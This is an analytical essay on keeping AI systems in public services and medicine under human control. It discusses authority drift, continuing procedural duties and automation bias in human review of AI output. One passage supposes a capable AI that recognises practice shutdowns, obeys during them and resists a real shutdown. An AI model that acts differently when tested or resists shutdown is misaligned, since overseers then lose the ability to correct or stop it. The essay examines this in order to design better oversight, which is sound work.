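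The argument gives the caseworker no right to refuse to use the system, because it requires only that someone chose to use it, and her employer did. But it does protect her from blame for that choice. If an office ordered her to use the system, allowed her two minutes for each claim, and disciplined her for missing an error, it would be holding her accountable for something she could not control. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, described to Conn the danger of telling people to just sit there because the system works 99% of the time. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. The office should either give the caseworker enough time and authority to check properly or accept the blame itself.

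The argument gives the claimant a right to know who decided to use the software, and the office cannot answer her with "the system decided". The argument does not entitle her to a human alternative.

The claim about fairness looks too strong when applied to the translation agency. Taken literally, it would excuse the agency from answering for its AI system's mistakes, because competition left it unable to refuse the system. Nobody would accept this excuse from a haulage company that could survive only by skipping brake checks. Someone who could refuse only at a serious loss must therefore still count as able to refuse. But by that standard the caseworker could also have refused, by resigning. The argument does not establish how great a loss excuses someone. One reasonable ground for treating the two differently is that the agency selected the system, agreed its terms and keeps the profit,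 whereas the caseworker did none of these things.

### When the machine does better

Both arguments leave out how good the machine is. If a doctor refuses a diagnostic tool that is better than she is, her patients bear the consequences. Professionals and public bodies act on behalf of others and arguably owe them the best means reasonably available. Where AI is the best means, refusing it wrongs the people they serve. Floridi and colleagues warn that fear and misplaced concerns may lead a society to underuse AI.

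Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* makes the objection hard to dismiss. It examined MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI models examine all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers come in.

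In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system being tested receives a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case record, and if the record has no result for a test, the program invents a realistic one. A "judge" then scores the final diagnosis against the correct one from 1 to 5, and counts a 4 or 5 as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost.

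The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026) compares Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, with physicians. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency admissions, the tool scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If the gap on the very hard cases between the tool and physicians who used references carried over to real patients, a hospital that relied on those physicians and refused the tool would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

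The AI system's lead over physicians in the simulation may not carry over to real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. The physicians were internists or general practitioners, and Park reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 percentage points. The invented test results also add some uncertainty, because a realistic result may not be the one the patient would have had.

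Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that such benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, as well as final answers. SDBench does count costs, but the 83% is a rate of correct final answers, and a system could reach a correct answer through a risky and unnecessary biopsy. The evidence therefore does not yet support the title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft has begun work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which should be more informative.

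If that study confirms the advantage, it would be hard to justify asking a doctor to approve every diagnosis. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, reports that critics of AI regulation doubt whether people can properly oversee a machine that exceeds their own intellectual abilities. It adds that European lawmakers gave humans primacy anyway, as a choice of values. The figures from the very hard cases illustrate the critics' point. If a doctor who is right 36% of the time replaces the tool's diagnosis with her own whenever the two differ, the final diagnosis is always hers, and patients are no better off than if the hospital had never bought the tool. Her review helps only if she can tell when to overrule the tool.

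The hospital's managers have an easier task when they decide whether to use the tool at all. They can compare its past diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have, even if they couldn't have diagnosed any of the cases themselves. People can therefore make a competent choice about using AI even in a field where it outperforms them, if they eventually learn the right answers. This condition is harder to meet in a benefits office, where nobody may ever discover that a claimant who did not appeal was entitled to the money.

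The objection that AI performs better holds against a doctor or an office that refuses a better tool without good reason, because other people bear the result. But it does not show that they should give up the ability to refuse. A hospital can use the tool every day and still be able to stop, which will benefit its patients if an update makes the tool worse. Floridi and colleagues name diagnosis as a field where lost skills could leave society dangerously exposed when AI malfunctions. But keeping doctors practised at working without the tool takes hours they could have spent on other patients, so the objection still counts when a hospital decides how much of that ability to maintain.

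### A right to decide badly

The right to make decisions about oneself has to include the right to make bad ones, since someone allowed to make only correct choices would have no choice. Patients may refuse an effective treatment for poor reasons. By the same logic, a patient may insist on a human diagnosis even if an AI's would be more accurate. The hospital should tell her the error rates first so that she can make an informed choice.

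Her right weakens the more it burdens other people. If thousands of claimants ask for one of the office's few remaining caseworkers, those who cannot use an automated service, such as some disabled people, must also wait longer. The office could reasonably give those people priority and let everyone else choose between a quick automated answer and a slower human one.

Public bodies and professionals have no comparable right to decide badly, because they hold their powers for the benefit of others. But they do not lose their authority every time they make a bad decision. If a council withdraws a good claims system because of an unfounded rumour, it has served its residents poorly, and voters, a court or a regulator may be able to correct the mistake. The software company has no right to keep the system running, even if it is correct that the system is good.

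A rule requiring the office to use whichever option performs better would in effect give the decision right to whoever chose the measure of performance. A claims system could be faster than the caseworkers and agree more often with past decisions, yet do worse with families in unusual circumstances. No accuracy score can determine how to weigh the system's speed against its worse handling of those families' claims. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people are content to let machines make the decisions they would make themselves with enough intelligence, data and time, and want to intervene only where the machine's decisions differ from those. He described identifying such cases as an unsolved problem.

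A legislature's bad decision can do the most harm, because it binds people who would have chosen differently. UNESCO's rule on life and death decisions would let a hospital consult MAI-DxO but not leave the final decision to it. If the tool performs as well on real patients as it did in the simulation, and doctors often overrule it wrongly, patients would die because of a law based on that rule, including some who would have chosen to trust the tool. A democratic majority may have the authority to pass such a law, but if using AI needs a justification, as UNESCO holds, so does forbidding other people to use it, and that justification can go out of date. A parliament that restricted AI diagnosis based on the evidence available in 2026 would have to reconsider when the results from Boston came in.

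## The argument for a continuing duty

The case for a procedural duty that lasts as long as an AI system is in use has five premises:

1. People should keep the power to decide whether and how to use AI.
2. That power depends on facts that can change after approval: the system, the skills of staff, the supplier and the available alternatives.
3. A single test cannot show that such facts will stay the same.
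4. Identifiable parties can maintain these facts and check them.
5. Where authorities cannot specify or measure the right result, required steps are a workable substitute.

Therefore the law should impose continuing procedural duties.

The arguments from autonomy and responsibility support the first premise, although they assign the power to decide to different people in different cases. The rest of the argument applies whoever holds this power, because a council, a hospital and a parliament can all lose it in the same way. They can also use AI every day and still keep it.

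### Authority drift

In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), Arthur Sidney, an American lawyer who advises on technology policy, describes how organisations lose this power through "authority drift", the gradual transfer of practical decision power to AI systems or outside providers without an explicit decision to surrender control. Drift differs from delegation. A council that votes to let software close incomplete claims has delegated a decision, and its members can say when and why they did so. If caseworkers gradually stop reading the claims that the software has marked for payment, the software ends up deciding those claims without the council having voted to let it.

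Sidney argues that control requires more than a human "in the loop". A responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the particular function and have the practical and technical means to intervene. They must also keep that capacity as systems, suppliers and dependencies change. Sidney's Institutional Authority Test has six parts: authority, intervention authority, accountability, runtime governance, coordination and public legitimacy.

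On a natural reading of these terms, the benefits office could do well on some parts and badly on others. The council has authority over the claims system and is accountable to voters for it. But runtime governance is weak if only the software company can see what an update changes, and coordination is weak if caseworkers' complaints never reach anyone who can act on them. Sidney allows several bodies to share authority, provided there is a traceable path from evidence to a decision and from the decision to enforceable action. In the office, a caseworker who notices wrongful refusals might report them to the head of the office, who could then order a stop from a technician able to carry it out.

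Even with such a path, an organisation may be unable to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that it can keep its legal authority and physical access but find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. Their paper is about human extinction, but the point applies equally to a city office. They say the simple argument for an off switch assumes that people notice the danger in time, that it comes from components they can reach, and that stopping those components does not create a greater hazard. In the benefits office, the first two assumptions could hold but the third could fail, because claimants would miss their rent if the system stopped.

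Sienicki and Sienicki make the capacity to intervene a function of six factors:

C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

L is the ability to locate the process that has gone wrong, O is how observable its behaviour is, A is the availability of someone with effective authority, and I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts. D is how far important functions depend on the system, and B is the availability of an independent fallback. Because f is not specified, the expression works as a checklist and cannot produce a score. An inspection of the software alone would miss D and B, the factors that trap the benefits office. The fallback has to be independent of the failure it guards against. If the office's backup program runs on the same general-purpose model as its main one, a single faulty update could disable both.

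The US government's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, involved dependence on a much larger scale. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let its product be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense then designated the company a supply chain risk, which would bar the department's contractors from doing business with it. The government also announced a ban on Anthropic products in federal agencies, but it set a six-month phase-out and later softened the ban. Claude would have been hard to remove at any speed, because Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into products that agencies use.

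The phase-out is ambiguous evidence of dependence. Goodwin and Salem take it as a sign that officials were not acting on a real security concern, in which case they had no reason to hurry. But Goodwin and Salem also argue that the government would have been badly placed to respond if the threat had been real. The case is clearer evidence that a supplier can end up deciding a question that a legislature could have settled. According to Goodwin and Salem, Anthropic's resolve prevented the contested military uses, rather than any law or oversight mechanism.

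Drift is not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki note that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures make it easier to stop. The facts can also change for the better, for example if a rival supplier enters the market. The second premise requires only that they can change for the worse without anyone deciding on the change or noticing it.

It is harder to say whether a council may give up the power on purpose. After a proper debate, it might decide that keeping staff who can sort claims by hand costs too much. Read literally, the first premise would forbid this. That seems too strict, since organisations abandon old methods all the time and are often right to. A milder version, which is easier to defend, would let an organisation give up the ability to stop a system only through a recorded decision that someone is accountable for, and perhaps not at all where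 people's basic income is at stake. Even under this version, someone must check from time to time that the ability still exists, because otherwise the office could lose it before the council decides.

### Approvals that outlast the facts

A passed test goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change, and even small risks of change add up over the years. As an illustration, suppose each of the four facts in the second premise has a 5% chance per year of changing for the worse, independently of the others. The chance that all four still hold is 0.95⁴, or 81%, after one year and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, after five. If the office checked all four every year and repaired whatever had failed, the chance would return to 100% at each check and never fall below 81%.

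The case for repeated tests is weaker for a machine with fixed software, no network connection and a mechanical switch. One good test might remain informative for years, although the machine's operators could still forget how to work without it.

Repeating a check doesn't help if it covers the wrong thing. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, warns that a system can keep its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes. Staff can defer to a tool introduced to support their decisions until it effectively makes them. A model adopted to summarise documents can end up ranking them, which exposes the company to different legal risks. A provider's routine update can change how a system behaves without triggering a new review. In the benefits office, the council might have approved software to sort claims, and a manager might later use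 its "investigator" marks to decide which neighbourhoods to inspect for fraud. An annual check that the approval is on file would miss this change.

Erpenbach's remedy is a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk and under the same duty, as when someone approved it. She advises company boards to treat major model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other tools as events that may reopen an approval. She gives no figures on how often actual use diverges from what was approved, but her objection doesn't depend on them, because paperwork cannot reflect a change that nobody has reported.

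The objection is a reason to require reviews of actual use rather than renewed paperwork. Reviews triggered by events such as updates would also cover changes made between annual checks, so an update in February would not have to wait until the following January. Scheduled reviews would still be needed, because people come to defer to a machine gradually, with no single event to trigger a review.

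### Who can maintain and check the facts

Liu and Xu describe a division of labour for high-risk AI: developers build in the means to intervene, users receive training in control, and regulators enforce compliance. Most of the relevant facts are available to one of these parties. For example, the provider knows when it has changed the model, and the office can count how many caseworkers have sorted a claim by hand this year.

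The office learns about the provider's changes only if someone tells it. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), a commentary by Sidney, points out that purchase contracts determine whether a public body gets usable logs, notices of changes, test information and rights to intervene. If the terms are weak, Sidney writes, the government may be "buying functionality while surrendering control". Sidney also recommends that someone inside each agency be able to halt or narrow a system's use without first going through complicated internal reviews. The commentary calls for records of who approved the system, with what limits, what changed afterwards and who chose to keep relying on it, so that an outside inspector could find the responsible person.

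Responsibility for alternatives is harder to assign. The office can maintain its manual routine, but it cannot create a second supplier, and a second supplier would help little if both products ran on the same model. Some facts may also be impossible to check. Goodwin and Salem note that people cannot readily identify finished code as written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers who could vouch for their own work could not vouch for every outside component. The fourth premise therefore holds for most of the relevant facts but not all, and a law requiring organisations to certify the rest would encourage false certificates.

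Checking could also make control worse. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that an organisation can gain formal governance while losing actual control. As regulation grows, the organisation divides responsibility among its compliance, legal, risk, ethics and technology departments until it is unclear who may act. It sets up visible structures, such as advisory committees without a veto, that have little connection to operational decisions. It relies on suppliers whose systems it cannot inspect, although it remains accountable for the results. With more layers of procedure, problems also take longer to reach someone with the power to solve them.

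Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis for others to test and offers no data. Dependence on suppliers seems a poor example of harm done by regulation, since a company that buys an AI system depends on the seller with or without a law. The worry about divided responsibility is more convincing. If five departments must approve a stop order, the office may be less able to stop the system than it was before the law existed. A duty to name one person with the power to stop the system, and to time a practice stop, would help prevent this. Frimpong's hypothesis is therefore a reason to judge procedures by whether they make stopping easier.

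Sidney told Imminent in an interview that very few institutions have stopped or overridden an AI system they had bought, so it is hard to learn much from past cases. Institutions could lack the power to stop these systems, or most systems could have given them no good reason to. Sidney's clearest example was SyRI, a Dutch government system that scored people's risk of welfare and tax fraud. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague found it unlawful because its opaque matching of data did not adequately protect privacy. A court had to intervene from outside, which supports giving someone other than the deployer the power to check the system.

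### Required steps in place of results

If the right result is known and measurable, the law can demand it directly. The fifth premise is about cases where this is impossible. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that such cases are common with AI. To write a fixed rule, a regulator has to know exactly which actions or outcomes are appropriate. For example, under a strict ban on using race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could prevent developers from detecting the problem. AI systems also differ so much, and change so quickly, that no single design standard or performance test would suit them all.

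Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation, which requires organisations to run their own risk management systems but lets them decide many of the details. They compare it to a leash, which allows a dog to explore but protects other people only if someone is holding it. Yorke, who applies the same approach to public services, says an organisation's knowledge of its own task can justify letting it decide such details. But the approach also needs continuing scrutiny and regulators with enough capacity.

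This suits controllability because a parliament cannot know how many claims each benefits office should be able to sort by hand within two days of a shutdown, or what the equivalent would be for a hospital laboratory. But it can require each organisation to set a target, explain it, test whether staff can meet it and report the result. The organisation uses its local knowledge, and the regulator checks whether it did what it promised.

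The main alternative is outcome-based regulation, which relies on duties of result. Reed and colleagues explain that outcome-based rules become much less strict once a regulator publishes guidance. Enforcement policies often state or imply that an organisation that followed the guidance need only put the failure right for the future. They add that such regimes mainly require organisations to design and run suitable governance systems. A legislature that chose duties of result over procedural duties could therefore end up with many of the same procedures.

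### The comparison with administrative law

Courts and legislatures have long supervised bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American administrative law handles this. Congress creates expert agencies because it lacks their knowledge, and the judges who review the agencies' decisions often lack it too. An agency may also pursue aims other than those Congress gave it, for example because the industry it regulates has captured it. Judges who cannot tell whether a decision is correct can still check that the agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave the reasons it acted on, rather than reasons invented afterwards.

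A 1983 case that Caputo cites shows how this works. The US road safety agency had dropped a rule that would have required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. The judges could see that the agency had ignored an obvious option without calculating how many lives airbags would save.

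A regulator could supervise the benefits office in a similar way. Even without knowing how to sort claims, it could notice that the office held its practice shutdown in the quietest week of the year, or that it found the same fault three years in a row and never fixed it. Required steps can therefore partly make up for a supervisor's lack of expertise, which is the fifth premise.

Caputo addresses a different question, when people should let AI systems take part in governing AI, and accepts that administrative law often does not fit AI governance. The comparison is weaker here partly because judges usually review a particular decision, with a date and a file, whereas an office that keeps using a system may never make a decision that anyone could review. A procedural duty would have to create both an occasion for review and a record to review. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case.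 A car insurer had good reason to challenge the airbag decision, but a claimant is unlikely to sue because an office skipped a practice shutdown, and may never hear about it. A regulator would need money and staff to look for breaches itself.

Reasons are another weak point. People at an agency write reasons that other people can question. A language model can also explain its output fluently, but the explanation may not describe what caused that output. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, and monitoring of their written reasoning could one day offer better guarantees than human agencies do. The argument for a continuing duty does not need to rely on this hope if the people who run the office provide the required explanations. They can explain why they kept the system, even if they cannot explain how it sorted a particular claim.

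### An empty procedural shell

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns that human oversight of automated legal decisions could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's fundamental rights. Koulu attributes this risk to oversight being easy to write into law and easy to verify. A digital record that a person pressed the button or ticked the box does not prove that they thought about the case. People also supervise automated systems badly, whether from boredom, too many alerts or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

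Coglianese and Crum describe a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona that shows that a human's presence may provide little control over an AI. The AI in a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but could not classify her. The human "driver", who was there to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. A record of whether someone was at the wheel would still have shown full compliance.

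Koulu's criticism concerns people who review or approve a machine's decisions. It is a weaker objection to a duty to practise working without the machine, because a practice shutdown can visibly fail. If the office switches the system off for a day and caseworkers sort only 60 of the 500 claims that arrive, the exercise has failed even if someone signs it off. But organisations can also make these exercises an empty formality by warning staff weeks in advance, bringing in retired colleagues for the day or choosing easy claims. Unplanned outages are a useful check, because an office that passes every practice shutdown but cannot cope with a real outage has probably been practising the wrong thing.

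Koulu (2020) argues in *Human Control over Automation* that once the law defines rights and obligations in terms of human oversight, it becomes harder to question whether that oversight works at all. The same could happen to a duty to keep AI controllable. Consultants would sell compliance packages, regulators would count completed forms, and a critic who said that practice shutdowns achieved nothing would seem to be attacking safety. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the human involvement required by EU technology laws, including the AI Act, may provide the appearance of oversight without its substance. A legislature can reduce this danger by requiring the results of practice shutdowns and real outages to be published together, so that anyone can see whether success in practice predicts success in a real outage.

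### Systems that nobody can control

Very capable systems raise a more basic problem. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) writes that governance theory has always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have comparable cognitive abilities. Rost calls this assumption load-bearing, meaning that existing ideas of governance may fail without it. The comparison with administrative law also relies on it. Judges know less about cars than the road safety agency does, but they can follow its reasoning and notice what it left out. They might be unable to do either with a system far more intelligent than any person.

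A procedural duty could do harm by giving people false reassurance. A practice shutdown is informative only if the system behaves as it would in an emergency. A system that could recognise the exercise, and had some reason to avoid being shut down, might obey in every exercise but resist in a real emergency. Successful exercises would then increase confidence without making anyone safer. The premise that identifiable parties can check the relevant facts would be false for such a system.

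This objection does not defeat the argument for systems like the one in the benefits office, whose main dangers are faulty updates and forgotten skills. For very capable systems, it limits what a test can prove. A system that fails to stop when told is not controllable in that respect, however intelligent it is, but stopping once is only weak evidence that it will stop next time. A law could therefore require an end to a system's use if it fails the test, without permitting its use just because it passes.

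The duty also covers the decision whether to use AI at all, which people can make even if they cannot control a system once it is running. For safety-critical uses, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends first limiting where, when and how AI may enter decision-making, because some risks are too great and the technology is too underdeveloped. Human oversight comes only after that, for uses that someone has judged acceptable. If a deployer must show that it can keep control before and during use, and nobody knows how to show this for a certain kind of system, the deployer is not allowed to use it. A law gives false reassurance when it accepts the completed procedure as proof of control.

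Part of the objection still holds, because the benefits office can refuse a dangerous system, but its refusal does not contain one that someone else has released. If very capable systems turn out to be uncontrollable, a duty on each deployer will not be enough, and the important decision will be whether anyone may build or release them.

### From the premises to a legal duty

The five premises leave open whether the law should act, because organisations might do all of this voluntarily. Some will, but many have a weak incentive. The office pays for the practice shutdowns, while claimants suffer most of the harm if it cannot cope without the system. The burden also has to be reasonable. One practice day a year takes less than half of one per cent of a caseworker's working time, although keeping real skill would take more. That may be worthwhile for a system that decides when people receive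 their benefits, but not for one that drafts the minutes of meetings. The argument therefore supports a duty only where losing the ability to stop using a system would seriously harm people.

The law already imposes some continuing duties to monitor. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) applies one from the company law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, directors and officers may be liable if they fail to set up a reasonable system for keeping them informed, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it or its warnings. But liability requires bad faith, so those who are merely careless can avoid it. The doctrine shows that courts can apply a duty that lasts for years, but it would do little about authority drift, which happens without anyone choosing it.

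A procedural duty of this kind would add to technical requirements but could not replace them, because most of its steps depend on technical features. An office cannot practise stopping a system that has no stop mechanism, or investigate a change that the system did not log. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats specifying a system's task beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards as the substance of oversight, because it considers live monitoring by people structurally compromised. Caseworkers also cannot make a system controllable by following a procedure carefully, and the paper cites Li and colleagues, who argue that developers must treat controllability during operation as a design objective alongside alignment.

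The fifth premise supports the same conclusion, since under it required steps are appropriate only where authorities cannot specify or measure the right result. Coglianese and Crum, who generally oppose uniform performance tests for AI, would still expect a car's AI-assisted brakes to pass the standard test for brakes. Similarly, a law can require a stop order in the benefits office to take effect within a minute, and an inspector can time it. It would be a mistake to let the software company replace that requirement with a documented process for considering how fast a stop should be. If a review finds that the system can now send emails that a stop order cannot block, the office should improve the stop mechanism before it conducts another review.

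## When a human decision is more than a formality

On most days, human control at a benefits office consists of a caseworker opening a claim, seeing that the software has marked it for an investigator, and clicking "approve" to confirm the referral. Her approval is a decision if she would probably have acted differently had the mark been wrong. If she would have approved the referral anyway, she only recorded a result that the software had determined.

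### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong mark, the caseworker needs information, namely the claimant's documents and the factors that led the software to flag the claim. If she sees only the word "investigate", she has no basis for disagreeing. She needs enough competence to sort a claim herself and to know where the software tends to go wrong, and she needs time to read. She needs authority to change the mark without asking a manager or lowering her performance score. She also needs a working means to intervene, so that her change takes effect before the investigator's letter goes out.

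A single missing condition can turn the approval into a formality, and an office can lose any of them without noticing. Competence is especially easy to lose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills overseers need, and that developers tell users to "double-check" an agent's work but give them almost no tools for doing so. Information about the most advanced models is also becoming scarcer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. A reviewer may therefore meet every other condition and still not see what she is approving.

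In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach her own objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. That standard is hard for the caseworker to meet, because she sees the software's mark before she reads the claim.

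Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, agrees with the committee and adds that the reviewer must have real permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. The first two concern the reviewer and the organisation around her. Contestability concerns the claimant, who may not know that AI influenced the case and needs notice, reasons and an effective way to challenge the outcome. A right to challenge does not turn a caseworker's click into a real decision, but if she has been approving everything, claimants who can challenge their refusals are among the people most likely to expose it.

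Marnie Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, asks when someone who signed an AI-assisted decision is at fault in civil law. The paper, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), compares Spain and France and proposes four conditions of effective control: the person must have the relevant information, understand how the system works, be genuinely able to contradict it, and have the power to intervene. The list omits time, although a caseworker with ten seconds per claim has no real chance to contradict the system. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability as evidence, separate from control. A log can prove that the caseworker spent ten seconds on a claim, but it doesn't give her more time to review it.

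Even if oversight was poor, a claimant would still have to show that it caused her loss, which is difficult if a careful reviewer might also have missed the error. Some courts can deal with this through the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing the chance of a better outcome. The caseworker's lack of control also does not automatically make the office or the software company liable. Silva Urdaneta would have the court ask who controlled the conditions that mattered. An office quota that left ten seconds per claim would point to the office, while software that hid the claimant's documents would point to the company.

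Without such an inquiry, the blame tends to fall on whoever signed. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest warns that legally requiring people to provide oversight they cannot reliably provide makes them a "liability sponge" for the system's defects. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

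### Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

A wrong suggestion can mislead even a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

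These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they were measured against results with correct advice, which presumably helped, rather than results with no advice. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. Still, the participants were specialists reading the kind of image they read at work, and experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

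A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts crossed that line to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake of their own in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the AI was presumably right in many of the 560 assessments and could not have misled anyone in those, so when its advice was wrong, the experts must have followed it more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not change how often they followed wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

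The pathologists had committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, which may explain part of the difference from the radiologists. The benefits office could do the same by hiding the software's mark until the caseworker has entered her own. She would need more time for each claim, but her view would be closer to the independent one that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants.

Motivation and effort matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) varied, among other things, whether people who rejected an AI system's label also had to supply the correct one. According to the *International AI Safety Report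 2026* (2026), the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Caseworkers would probably also correct fewer wrong marks if their office asked for one click to approve a mark but a written explanation to change it.

People can also improve on the AI, although recent gains are small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model's answers with a combination that relied on people where the model's confidence was low. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 77.8%. The actual method fell far short because the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was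 right.

In a further test, Xu and colleagues gave people the model's top two answers on items where it had low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from overriding wrong ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports better results on a narrower task, checking whether statements in AI outputs are true. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. An AI assistant also made the human raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This suggests that the caseworker's screen should highlight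 the two conflicting payslips and leave the conclusion to her.

The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks in six domains. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. On average, combining human and AI judgements improved little on the better of the two.

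People who see software's answers before deciding can become more accurate while correcting fewer of its errors, because they copy its right answers along with its wrong ones. Suppose software sorts 90 of 100 claims correctly. A caseworker working alone sorts 80 correctly, including five of the ten that the software gets wrong. When she sees the software's answers, she accepts all but one, which is wrong. She now sorts 91 claims correctly, but she is a much weaker check on the software, because she catches one of its errors when she could have caught five.

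### How many errors a review corrects

Manheim and Homewood's method of multiplying three rates also shows which improvement to a review would help most. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in a month. Caseworkers examine 90% of the cases, notice half of the errors in those, and act on 80% of the errors they notice. If the errors are spread evenly across cases, the share corrected is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

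The office corrects 36 errors and leaves 64. Of those 64, ten are in cases nobody examined, 45 are errors a caseworker missed when she examined the case, and nine are errors she noticed but didn't correct. The table shows the effect of improving one rate while the other two stay the same.

| Change | Errors corrected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 36 |
| Examine all cases instead of 90% | 40 |
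| Act on 90% of noticed errors instead of 80% | 40.5 |
| Notice 60% of errors instead of 50% | 43.2 |
| Act on all noticed errors | 45 |
| Notice all errors in examined cases | 72 |

Because the three rates multiply, an extra percentage point helps most when added to the lowest, which here is the rate at which caseworkers notice errors. An office that wants to correct more errors should therefore begin with the information, competence and time caseworkers need to notice them. Authority and a working means to intervene mainly affect whether a caseworker acts on an error she has seen. They would become the priority if, for example, caseworkers noticed most errors but feared a reprimand for slowing the queue.

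Examining every case is the easiest of these changes to require and verify, but it helps least and can even achieve nothing. If the same staff examine all the cases in the same hours, they have 10% less time for each one. If the share of errors they notice then falls from 50% to 45% as a result, the office is back at 36.

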